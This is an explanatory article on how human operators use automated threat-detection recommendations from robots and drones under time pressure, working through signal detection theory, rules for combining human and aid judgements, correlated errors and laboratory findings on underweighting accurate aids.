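# How operators use automated recommendations when they detect threats in video with robots under time pressure

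## What does a human-robot threat detection team do, and how is its performance measured?

In human-robot threat detection for security and military work, a robot or drone supplies video, software assesses whether it shows a threat, and a person makes the final decision. The threat may be a gun under a coat, a bomb in a bag or an intruder at a fence. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined people's use of such software for decades, mostly in studies of automated decision aids. They ask whether the person decides better with the software's recommendations than without them, and how far the two together fall short of what they could achieve.

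A patrol robot in a warehouse yard at night might film a man walking towards a side door with something long under his coat. He could be a burglar with a crowbar or a night-shift worker with an umbrella. On a screen in the control room, a red box labelled "threat" appears around him. The operator has about five seconds before he reaches the door to decide whether to lock it and send a guard or let him in.

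### From camera to decision

The robot's camera records the scene as video frames. Neither the software nor the operator can recover detail lost to darkness, distance or the robot's shaking. Detection software then scores how closely the picture resembles the threats in its training data. If the score is above a threshold set by the designers, the display shows "threat"; otherwise it shows "clear" or nothing. The operator looks at the picture and any label, decides, and acts.

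After the software produces a score, the operator receives a recommendation of "threat" or "clear", sometimes with a confidence rating such as 80%, and then makes a decision. The robot, drone or program that gives the recommendation is called the aid, though a human teammate can also give one over the radio. If the aid marks only threats, the absence of a mark amounts to a recommendation of "clear". The operator usually sees the same video that the software has processed, so their judgements are not independent, and one dark patch can mislead both.

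### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Every decision ends in one of four ways.

| | Operator answers "threat" | Operator answers "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless scene | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that the operator calls threats, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that she calls threats. The remaining real threats are misses and the remaining harmless scenes are correct rejections, so these two rates determine the other two.

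Percentage correct is a poor substitute for them, because it depends on the base rate, the share of scenes that really contain a threat. Where one scene in a hundred contains a threat, an operator who answers "clear" every time is right 99% of the time and catches nobody. (Rare threats also make most alerts false, even when the aid is good.)

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate how well someone tells threats from harmless scenes from how ready they are to raise the alarm. *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, describes the usual version. The theory uses a single number to represent how much evidence for a threat each scene gives the observer. Threats produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies. For example, an umbrella can bulge like a rifle, and a pistol may leave no bulge. The evidence from harmless scenes and from threats forms two overlapping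 bell curves of equal width. The observer picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and answers "threat" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Because the curves overlap, no criterion eliminates both misses and false alarms, and lowering it to catch more threats also raises more false alarms.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to estimate both d′ and the criterion, c:

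d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An operator with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of −½[1 + (−1)] = 0. A d′ of 0 would mean that she was guessing. A c of 0 means that she favors neither answer. A positive c means that she needs more evidence before she answers "threat", and a negative c means that she needs less.

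Suppose a colleague has 69% hits and 7% false alarms. His z values are about 0.5 and −1.5, so his d′ is also 2, but his c is 0.5. He tells threats from harmless scenes just as well, but needs stronger evidence before he reports a threat. Comparing only hit rates would make him look like the worse detector.

Whether his caution is a fault depends on the job. Landy derives the best criterion from the base rate and from what each outcome is worth. In simplified form, the operator should answer "threat" when the evidence is at least β times as probable under a threat as under a harmless scene, where

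β = (harmless scenes ÷ threats) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The best value of c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. If one scene in a hundred contains a threat, a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and d′ is 2, then β is 99 and the best c is about 2.3. An operator who adopted this criterion would catch roughly one threat in ten. That rate seems absurdly low because the example assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best c returns to 0. In security work, the best criterion is raised by the rarity of threats but lowered by the disastrous consequences of missing one.

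The formulas are less reliable when threats vary more than harmless scenes do. The curves then differ in width, and a d′ computed from one pair of rates will change even when only the criterion has moved. In a small experiment, an operator may also catch every threat, and z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. A common fix is to add half a trial to each of the four cells of the table, which slightly changes the estimate.

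The measure d′ is useful for studying teams because it can be calculated in the same way for the operator alone, the aid alone and the operator working with the aid. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared the d′ of each participant working with an aid with the values predicted by formulas for combining two judgements. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, either unaided or with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

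### Advice with the scene, or after a first answer

In one common experimental design, people see the recommendation together with the scene, as they do in the warehouse. Researchers also test people without the aid. This design resembles real work, and comparing the two conditions shows whether the aid raises d′ on average.

An operator's answers cannot show whether the aid changed her mind about a particular scene. Suppose the aid wrongly marks ten harmless scenes as threats, and the operator calls six of them threats. Her answers would be the same whether the aid's red box changed her mind all six times or she would have mistaken the umbrellas in those scenes for rifles anyway.

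In the other main design, people make their own judgment before they see the advice, which removes the ambiguity. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives a typical sequence, in a task unrelated to security. Participants read a person's profile, made a two-way prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, answered again and rated their confidence again. Researchers using this design can see, for each scene, whether the person's answer changed. The first answers also show how well the person does alone on the same material. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the human's own prediction to calculate the best result that anyone could get by combining it with the AI's, and then measures how far the actual result falls short.

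Asking operators to answer before they see the recommendation changes the behaviour under study. The first answer takes time that an operator with five seconds may not have. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest that answering first also encourages independent reflection. An operator who has just answered "clear" may be reluctant to change her answer. The rate at which operators follow recommendations in this design may not hold when they see the alert and the picture together.

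Some variants give advice only on request or after a forced delay. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. They compared advice shown alongside the faces with advice on request and, in another experiment, with advice that appeared only when a participant's first answer contradicted the AI's.

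Studies of automated aids can differ in what they measure as well as in the order of events. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, described experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain. In one experiment, the aid's answer of "present" or "absent" came before the student's. In others it came afterwards, and the students could not revise their answers. At the end, they chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or on the aid's. That choice measures willingness to hand over the whole job rather than willingness to follow one recommendation about one slide.

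### Kinds of time pressure

"Time pressure" covers at least three situations, and they squeeze the operator in different places.

An exposure limit restricts how long the scene is visible. Dzindolet and colleagues showed each slide for about three quarters of a second and then let people take as long as they liked to answer. People could use that time to consider the recommendation, but not to gather more evidence from the slide. Rieger and Manzey (2020) also limited inspection to 4.5 seconds per X-ray image in one condition of a luggage-screening task.

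When the time to respond is limited, operators can see the scene until they answer, but considering the recommendation leaves them less time to examine the scene. Researchers may enforce a strict deadline or only make people feel pressed for time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), for example, put timers on the screen for some participants and not for others.

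Time pressure can also come from the number of scenes. An operator who gets twelve alerts a minute has an average of five seconds for each, but she can spend one second on an easy scene and fifteen on a hard one. She can't shift time between scenes this way when each has its own limit. In the warehouse, the man's approach limits how long the operator has to answer, and he may walk out of the frame, which would also limit how long she can see him.

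### Following, misuse and trust

An operator follows an aid when she gives the answer it recommends. Many papers call this "reliance". Researchers who study alarms use that word more narrowly, to mean treating a scene as safe when the aid raises no alert, and they call acting on an alert "compliance". An operator can do one without the other. For example, she may check every red box but also search the unmarked scenes herself.

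Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that established much of the vocabulary, used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. For a single decision, misuse means following an automated aid when it is wrong, and disuse means rejecting it when it is right. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the probability that a participant erred when the aid had erred, and disuse as the probability that a participant erred when the aid was correct. Both measures include mistakes that participants would have made without the aid.

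They also described a standard for judging policy, under which a rational decision maker relies on the aid whenever doing so brings the most gain or the least loss. The two standards can conflict. If an aid is right nine times in ten, and an operator alone is right seven times in ten and cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, her best policy is always to follow the aid. But this counts as misuse every time the aid errs. A count of misuse therefore does not by itself prove poor judgement.

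*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It describes overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do and tends to lead to misuse, and distrust as trust that falls short of what the system can do and tends to lead to disuse. The paper distinguishes this attitude from behaviour, partly because an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but not have the time. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of the operator's decisions.

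Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Dzindolet and colleagues took the term from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Kokje and colleagues define it by the neglect of contradictory information. Under either definition, it is one possible cause of misuse. Operators can also misuse an aid without this bias, for example if they study the video carefully, cannot tell whether it shows a threat, and follow a wrong alert.

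### Where the evidence comes from

Very little of the evidence on these questions comes from operators watching threat video. Most comes from related tasks, such as simulated drone strikes, sonar, face matching, and finding camouflaged soldiers in still photographs or judging coloured dots. Baggage screening is perhaps the closest, since screeners also search cluttered images for rare, dangerous items, often in a hurry. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) studied it with an automated aid and under time pressure in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. However, X-ray images of baggage do not show people moving. No published experiment appears to combine moving video, a robot, a deadline and a comparison of human with automated advice.

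Research is also scarce on people who detect threats without automated aid. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (Adiarte et al., 2025) reviews experiments on how well police, military or security personnel spot threats in moving images. The reviewers searched five research databases and kept four studies from 14,812 records. They excluded automated detection, so the review cannot show how much work exists on aided operators, but it does show how little research on unaided detection there is to build on. This is partly because of secrecy, since the reviewers could not use classified documents and agencies may not share what they learn with one another.

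Suitable footage is also hard to get. To score a hit or a false alarm, a researcher must know whether the person on screen was armed, and footage of real attacks is scarce. Three of the four studies used staged video. Experiments with dots or faces avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right answer to every trial. The experimenter can also run hundreds of trials in an hour.

Steyvers and Kumar note that many laboratory studies simulate the AI, fixing in advance how often it is right. They also note that studies often involve low stakes, require little expertise and last a single session. A real detector tends to fail on some of the same scenes that people misjudge, such as a person in a dark coat in a dark yard. A simulated one may fail on scenes that any participant could judge correctly at a glance, which makes its errors unusually easy to catch.

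## How much better could operator and aid be together than apart?

An operator and an aid can do better together than either does alone, because each sometimes has evidence that the other lacks. The gain depends on how the operator combines the two judgements and how often both make the same mistake. Signal detection theory gives the exact result for several ways of combining judgements, so the performance of real teams can be compared with it.

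Suppose the warehouse operator has a d′ of 2 and the aid a d′ of 3. Half the scenes contain threats, and neither judge favors either answer. Their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to misjudge a harmless scene that the aid got wrong than one it got right. Each judge's accuracy is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of the area under the standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point. The operator alone is right in Φ(1) = 84.1% of scenes, and the aid alone in Φ(1.5) = 93.3%.

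### Pooling the evidence

Optimal weighting, the best rule, requires the aid to report how strong its evidence is, not just draw a red box. The operator then adds this evidence to her own, weighting each in proportion to its d′.

The calculation is short. Put both judges' evidence on a scale where its standard deviation is 1, so that a threat raises the operator's evidence by 2 on average and the aid's by 3. With weights of 2 and 3, a threat raises the weighted sum by 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the sum is only √(2² + 3²) = √13. Dividing 13 by √13 gives a team d′ of √13, or 3.61. In general,

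d′team = √(d′²operator + d′²aid).

Accuracy rises to Φ(1.80) = 96.4%, three points above the aid alone. Errors fall from 67 to 36 in a thousand scenes.

An operator who doesn't know how good the aid is might simply count both equally. For this rule, uniform weighting,

d′team = (d′operator + d′aid) / √2,

which is 3.54 in the example, or 96.1% accuracy. Ignorance of the exact weights costs very little here because the two judges are fairly close in ability. If the operator's d′ were 1, equal weights would give the team a d′ of 2.83, less than the aid's 3. The team falls below its better member whenever the weaker one has less than about 41% of the better one's sensitivity.

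*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested that limit on pairs of people looking for a faint target in displays that lasted 85 milliseconds. Partners who disagreed talked until they settled on an answer. The same formula predicted the pairs' results, although the researchers derived it differently, by assuming that partners tell each other only how confident they are. When the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, most pairs below the limit did worse than the better partner alone.

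Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, gives a version of the optimal weighting formula for teams of any size. He measures a team's efficiency as the squared ratio of its actual d′ to its ideal d′. In some conditions, his teams of people judging noisy graphical displays reached 80% or more. In the warehouse example, always following the aid would give an efficiency of 9/13, or 69%.

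### When the aid gives only "threat" or "clear"

A red box that is either on or off hides the strength of the aid's evidence. The operator can still use it by changing how much evidence of her own she requires. Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985 as the contingent criterion model. After "threat" she lowers her criterion, and after "clear" she raises it. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best setting is

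β = [1 − p(threat | advice)] / p(threat | advice),

where p(threat | advice) is the probability of a threat given the recommendation alone. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, sets out the remaining steps. For the example they are:

1. After "threat", the probability of a threat is 0.933, so β = 0.067 / 0.933 = 0.072.
2. The operator's criterion is ln β divided by her own d′, which is −2.64 / 2 = −1.32. After "clear" it is +1.32.
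3. The aid marks 93.3% of threats. With her criterion lowered, the operator agrees in Φ(1 + 1.32) = 99.0% of these.
4. The aid misses the other 6.7%. With her criterion raised, she still catches Φ(1 − 1.32) = 37.5% of these.
5. The team's hit rate is 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 = 0.949.

The same calculation applies to harmless scenes, so the team is right 94.9% of the time. This is about halfway between the accuracy of the aid alone and that of optimal weighting, so reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or a no loses about half of the accuracy the operator could have added.

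Real threats are much rarer than this. If one scene in a hundred contains a threat, there is only a 12% chance that an alert from the same aid is correct. The best β after an alert is then about 7, so the operator should still want fairly strong evidence of her own. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β returns to 0.072. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2021) points out that the base rate and the costs move both criteria, the β after an alert and the β after no alert, together. The best distance between them, measured in ln β, depends only on the aid's own hit and false alarm rates.

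### Choosing one of the two answers

Cruder rules don't weigh evidence. If the operator knows that the aid is better and always follows it, the team is right 93.3% of the time but doesn't use her own evidence.

The team could also accept any answer on which both members agree and flip a coin when they disagree. Its hit rate is then the average of the two members' hit rates, (0.841 + 0.933) / 2 = 0.887, which is well below the aid's 0.933. In this example the aid is right in 72% of disagreements, but a coin flip picks its answer only half the time.

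An operator might instead follow the aid 93.3% of the time, which is how often it is right, and otherwise trust her own judgment. Bartlett and McCarley included this rule, called probability matching, because people often behave this way when they bet on uncertain outcomes. Her accuracy would be 0.933 × 0.933 + 0.067 × 0.841 = 92.7%, slightly worse than if she always followed the aid, because she overrules it at random and not in the scenes where it is likely to be wrong.

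A security team may prefer to raise the alarm if either the operator or the aid reports a threat. In the example, this either-report rule catches 98.9% of threats but raises false alarms in 21.5% of harmless scenes. Its overall accuracy is the same as the coin flip's, though its d′ is much higher. Requiring both to report a threat reverses the two error rates. The either-report rule is still a poor way to avoid misses. If designers lowered the aid's threshold until it caught 98.9% of threats by itself, it would raise false alarms in about 24% of harmless scenes, only slightly more than the either-report rule. Optimal weighting could catch as many threats with false alarms in only about 10%.

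| Rule | Team d′ | Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | 96.4% | 36 |
| Uniform weighting | 3.54 | 96.1% | 39 |
| Optimally shifted criterion | 3.27 | 94.9% | 51 |
| Better partner decides (aid alone) | 3.00 | 93.3% | 67 |
| Probability matching | 2.91 | 92.7% | 73 |
| Alarm if either reports a threat | 3.09 | 88.7% | 113 |
| Coin flip on disagreements | 2.42 | 88.7% | 113 |
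| Operator alone | 2.00 | 84.1% | 159 |

### When both make the same mistakes

Every figure in the table assumes independent errors, which is optimistic because operator and aid usually judge the same video.

Let ρ be the correlation between the operator's evidence and the aid's among scenes of the same kind, either all threats or all harmless. A ρ of 0 means independence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, give a formula for two correlated judges which, written in terms of d′, is

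d′team = √[(d′²operator + d′²aid − 2ρ d′operator d′aid) / (1 − ρ²)].

Sorkin's formula gives the same answer for a team of two. With a ρ of 0.4, the best possible d′ in the example falls from 3.61 to 3.12, and accuracy falls from 96.4% to 94.1%. Three quarters of the accuracy gain over the aid alone is lost, even though the operator is as good as before and weighs all the information perfectly.

The gain disappears when the correlation ρ is two thirds, the ratio of the operator's d′ to the aid's. This correlation arises if the aid already uses everything the operator can see and has further evidence of its own. If the correlation rises further, the formula gives a higher d′ again. Achieving that gain requires using the operator's evidence to estimate the noise that both share and subtracting it from the aid's evidence, which an operator with five seconds is unlikely to do.

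A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for at least one visual task. Steyvers and colleagues asked people and image-recognition programs to name objects, such as bears, boats and ovens, in 4,800 noisy pictures. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, but about 0.7 between two people. A second human operator may therefore add less than an equally accurate program would. Two judges who each have a d′ of 2 could together reach 88.4% accuracy if their correlation is 0.4, but only 86.1% if it is 0.7.

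More recent AI systems also share many errors with people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three human raters with language models on eight sets of questions, including some about unsafe plans and deceptive answers by AI systems. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two different models. These are correlations between right and wrong answers, which are lower than correlations between the underlying evidence. If the evidence follows bell curves, 0.41 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, and at that level the operator in the warehouse example would add almost nothing.

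Raters who had help from a model also made more of the model's mistakes. On questions that one model got wrong, raters without its help were 36.7% accurate and raters with it were 20.6% accurate, although the groups' overall accuracy hardly differed. Some of this is unavoidable, since anyone who takes advice will sometimes take bad advice. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the difference. But it suggests that errors measured while operator and aid work separately may understate how often they will err together.

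### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared errors do more damage if the operator doesn't allow for them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that also applies to rare threats. Suppose one case in a thousand is positive, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the positive cases and 1% of the others. After one flag, the probability that the case is positive is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same misleading shadow, the second adds no information and the probability is still 6.5%. Treating the second flag as independent confirmation in that case is called correlation neglect.

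Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake while estimating an unknown quantity. The person and the AI each average several cues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The strength of each one's evidence is its precision, τ, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The person knows both precisions but assumes λ is zero, and so counts the shared cues twice. Performance is scored by squared error.

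In this model, the aid alone beats the aided operator when

τoperator (τprior + τoperator + τaid) < 2λ τaid (τprior + τaid),

where τprior is the precision of what she knew beforehand. A better aid and a larger overlap both make this more likely. The warehouse example can be put into the formula because precision is proportional to d′². The operator's precision is then 4 and the aid's is 9. With no prior knowledge, the condition becomes 4 × 13 < 162λ, which is true when λ exceeds 0.32. So once the operator already has about a third of the aid's cues, the team would do better without her.

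The formulas for detection give the same result. An overlap of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.48. If the operator still uses weights of 2 and 3 at that correlation, the team's d′ is exactly 3, the same as the aid's. If ρ is 0.6, the team's accuracy falls to 92.6%, below the aid's own.

A weak aid can do harm in this model too. If the operator already knows a share λ of the aid's cues, and λ is more than half, the aid makes her worse unless its precision exceeds (τprior + τoperator)(2λ − 1). For an operator with a d′ of 2 and no prior knowledge, an aid with a d′ of 1 does harm once λ exceeds five eighths. An ideal decision maker would discount the shared cues and so could never do worse with the advice than without it.

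The model makes the simplifying assumption that the operator ignores the overlap completely and never learns about it. Real operators may do better, but Sorkin found a related bias in people who judged noisy displays with estimates from simulated teammates. They gave slightly too much weight to groups whose members tended to agree with one another, even when those groups provided no more information than others.

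An operator may also know about the overlap but not know how good the aid is, for instance on the first foggy night after a software update. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in that position can be sure of gaining from the advice. If the two judges' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the operator knows that the aid's signal tracks the truth to at least some minimum degree, a cautious rule that gives the aid a small weight is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if the aid is good enough, and the operator's own evidence noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models in forecasting and social science, so positively correlated errors may be the more common case.

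### When a weak aid harms a good operator

Even with independent errors, an aid that gives only "threat" or "clear" can leave a good operator worse off. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that such an aid can add. When operator and aid each have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. An aid with a d′ of 0.5 lifts the same operator only to about 1.08. If the aid has a d′ of 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing to the aid. As a rule of thumb, they give

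d′team ≈ √(d′²operator + d′²aid − 0.3 d′operator d′aid).

The benefit of working together is largest when the operator and the aid are about equally good at detecting threats. The calculated benefits are upper limits because they assume that the two make independent errors and that the operator shifts her criterion for reporting a threat by exactly the right amount.

Suppose the warehouse operator, with her d′ of 2, gets a poor aid with a d′ of 1, which is right 69% of the time. If she shifts her criterion ideally, her accuracy rises from 84.1% to 86.0%. If she trusts the aid as much as the 93% aid from the earlier example, her accuracy falls to 80.0%, because she accepts weak evidence of a threat whenever the red box appears and dismisses fairly strong evidence when it doesn't, even though the aid is wrong almost a third of the time. She does worse than she would alone if she treats the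 aid as if it were right more than about 85% of the time, which means shifting her criterion roughly twice as far as she should. If she trusts it too little, she only misses some of the two percentage points it could have added.

With a good aid, the danger is trusting it too little. When the aid has a d′ of 3, an operator who makes only about half the ideal shift does no better than the aid alone, and one who shifts less does worse. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier experiments that people tend to give too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones.

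They recommend a calculation of this kind before anyone adds an aid to a system, or a human to an automatic one. The calculation would not settle whether the addition is worthwhile, because d′ does not measure effort. A weak aid may still be worth having if it reduces the operator's workload, but it can also increase that workload.

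## How do operators combine a recommendation with what they see?

Operators usually give a good aid's recommendations some weight, but too little. In several laboratory tasks, they did better with the aid than alone, but worse than if they had copied its recommendations. The most detailed measurements come from Bartlett and McCarley, whose participants were in almost the same position as the warehouse operator. The participants' d′ was about 2 when they worked alone, and the aid's was 3.

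### Better than alone, worse than the aid

Participants, recruited from an Australian university, imagined they were geologists sorting the dot images into orange and blue strains of a fictional mineral. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the two kinds of image looked much alike. The aid's recommendation appeared for one second before the image, which stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so there was no time pressure. The instructions gave the aid's accuracy as 93%, and participants learned after every image whether they had been right. After some practice, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid.

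Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants. In the first, the aid gave a colour and a number showing the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. The third restored the number and added a score, which rose by five points for each correct answer and fell by five for each error.

The aid raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58. If orange stands for a threat, hits rose from about 82% to 90%, and false alarms fell from about 14% to between 8% and 10%. Participants therefore made about 10 errors per 100 images with the aid and 16 without it, and they would have made 7 if they had copied the aid every time.

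A computer drew the aid's evidence at random, so the aid's errors were independent of the participants'. The combination rules from the last section therefore apply without adjustment for shared errors. The table compares these rules with the pooled results of the three experiments.

| Rule | Predicted d′ minus participants' actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 0.92 |
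| Optimally shifted criterion | 0.69 |
| Alarm if either reports a threat | 0.46 |
| Better partner decides | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 0.11 |
| Coin flip on disagreements | −0.27 |

Participants got about a third of the improvement that optimal weighting would have given. In the second experiment, the aid gave no numbers, so optimal weighting was impossible, but participants' criterion still fell 0.65 short of the optimally shifted one. This is disuse of an accurate aid, and neither a deadline nor ignorance of its accuracy can explain it.

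Results were worse with more realistic images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in X-ray images of baggage, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their aided performance was closest to the coin-flip rule, the least efficient rule in the table. It changed little across three experiments that varied when the recommendation appeared, how common knives were and how certain the target was.

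### Half the necessary shift

Probability matching comes closest to the participants' scores in the dot task, but they can't have been using it. Someone who follows the aid at random 93% of the time hardly ever disagrees with it, which would have produced a criterion shift about three times as large as the one Bartlett and McCarley measured.

They then fitted models that let the size of the shift, or the rate of following, vary between participants. In one, the contingent criterion model, each recommendation shifts a person's criterion. The average criterion was −0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", while the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Someone who thought the aid was right 78% of the time, instead of 93%, would make shifts of about this size.

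This habit may reflect a general tendency rather than a reaction to machines. People also adjust their criterion too little when threats become more common or errors have worse consequences, which researchers call "sluggish beta". A recommendation works much like a change in the base rate, since a threat is far more likely after a good aid raises an alert. An operator who underreacts to base rates would probably underreact to alerts too.

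The average shift explains only part of the loss. An operator with a d′ of 2 who shifted her criterion by 0.57 would be right about 92% of the time, but the participants were right about 90% of the time. Differences in how far people shift probably explain some of the rest. Someone who ignores the aid would score eight percentage points lower than this operator, while someone who shifts twice as far would score only about two points higher, so a group whose shifts vary around the average will do worse than an operator with the average shift.

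A different strategy fitted the data equally well. In this model, participants made up their own minds and, whenever the aid disagreed, gave in to it a fixed share of the time, however sure they were. In the warehouse example, the operator is right in 90% of scenes whether she shifts her criterion by 0.35 in each direction or gives in to the aid at random in 64% of disagreements. But she would accept about 26% of the aid's wrong recommendations with the first strategy and 70% with the second. With the second, she makes up for this by accepting slightly more of the right recommendations, which are far more numerous. Unlike an operator who gives in at random, one who shifts her criterion overrules the aid only if her own evidence is strong.

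Each participant in the dot task saw only about seven wrong recommendations in 100, which left little data on the cases where the strategies differ most. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the criterion model because they found it more plausible. The alternative fitted only if participants' rates of deferring to the aid were spread evenly from never to always, whereas under the criterion model nearly everyone shifted too little. They suggested varying the strength of the evidence to tell the two models apart. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, using an easier and a harder version of a task in which participants judged numerical readings. In the best-fitting model, people switched at random between shifting their criterion too little and deferring to the aid. If that is right, no single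 correction would bring operators up to ideal performance.

### Confidence ratings that nobody used

The numerical ratings in the first and third dot experiments had surprisingly little effect, given how informative they were. If both colours are equally common, the aid is right 99.8% of the time when the rating is 2.14, but only 65% of the time when it is 0.2. Nobody told participants these percentages, but they knew that a higher rating meant stronger evidence, so they could have copied the aid when the rating was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low.

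Yet d′ rose by slightly more in the second experiment, without ratings, than in the first. The comparison is not precise enough to rule out a benefit from the ratings of up to about 0.27, not far below the 0.31 that ideal use would have added. But participants did hardly better in the third experiment, with ratings and a score, than in the second. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that the arithmetic was the obstacle, since even equal weights would have come close to the best result. They suspect that participants avoided the effort of reading and remembering a number for every image.

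The format of the recommendation does not seem to have been the problem either. Bartlett's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, tested raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions in the same task. Aided performance remained highly inefficient with all four.

### Why better aids lead to less efficient use

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the comparison with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved performance. Compared with the best possible result, however, people used the 60% aid almost perfectly and the better aids badly. The best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to nearly ignore it, so the habit of underweighting recommendations does no harm in that case.

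Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied task difficulty as well as the quality of the aid in a study with 127 participants. They compared aided performance with an ideal calculated using the steps in their supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. Performance generally fell short of the ideal, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They attribute this to people not increasing their dependence on the aid enough as it gets better or the task gets harder.

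Efficiency can fall this way even though people follow good aids more often than bad ones. Suppose the warehouse operator, whose d′ is 2, always makes half the ideal shift, and half the scenes contain threats.

| Aid's accuracy | Operator agrees with aid: half shift | Operator agrees with aid: ideal shift | Errors in 1,000 scenes: half shift | Errors in 1,000 scenes: ideal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
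| 60% | 59% | 62% | 155 | 154 |
| 85% | 83% | 89% | 107 | 93 |
| 96% | 94% | 98% | 52 | 34 |

Her disuse of the best aid is hard to see because she agrees with it 94% of the time. But most of her disagreements are mistakes, and with an aid this good they raise her errors to 50% above the ideal total. She also makes more than the 40 errors the aid would make alone.

A harder task has a similar effect. Suppose an aid is right 93% of the time. In clear weather, an operator with a d′ of 2 who shifts her criterion by 0.66 is right in 93.0% of scenes, while the ideal shift would make her right in 94.9%. In fog, her d′ might fall to 1. She should then shift four times as far and do almost everything the aid recommends, which would make her right in 93.3% of scenes. If she still shifts by 0.66, she is right in only 84.8%, and the gap from the ideal grows from about two percentage points to more than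 eight.

Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues assigned different people to each condition, so no participant could compare a reliable aid with an unreliable one. Their result does not show how much an individual operator would adjust if their aid improved.

### Averaging on a scale

A yes-or-no answer reveals only whether a recommendation pushed someone over the line. If people answer on a scale before and after they see the advice, researchers can measure how far each recommendation moved them. The usual measure is the weight of advice,

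(B − A) / (R − A),

where A is the first answer, R the recommendation and B the second answer. Suppose the operator first puts the chance of a threat at 30%, the aid puts it at 80%, and she revises her answer to 45%. Her weight of advice is (45 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she stayed with her first answer, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the aid's.

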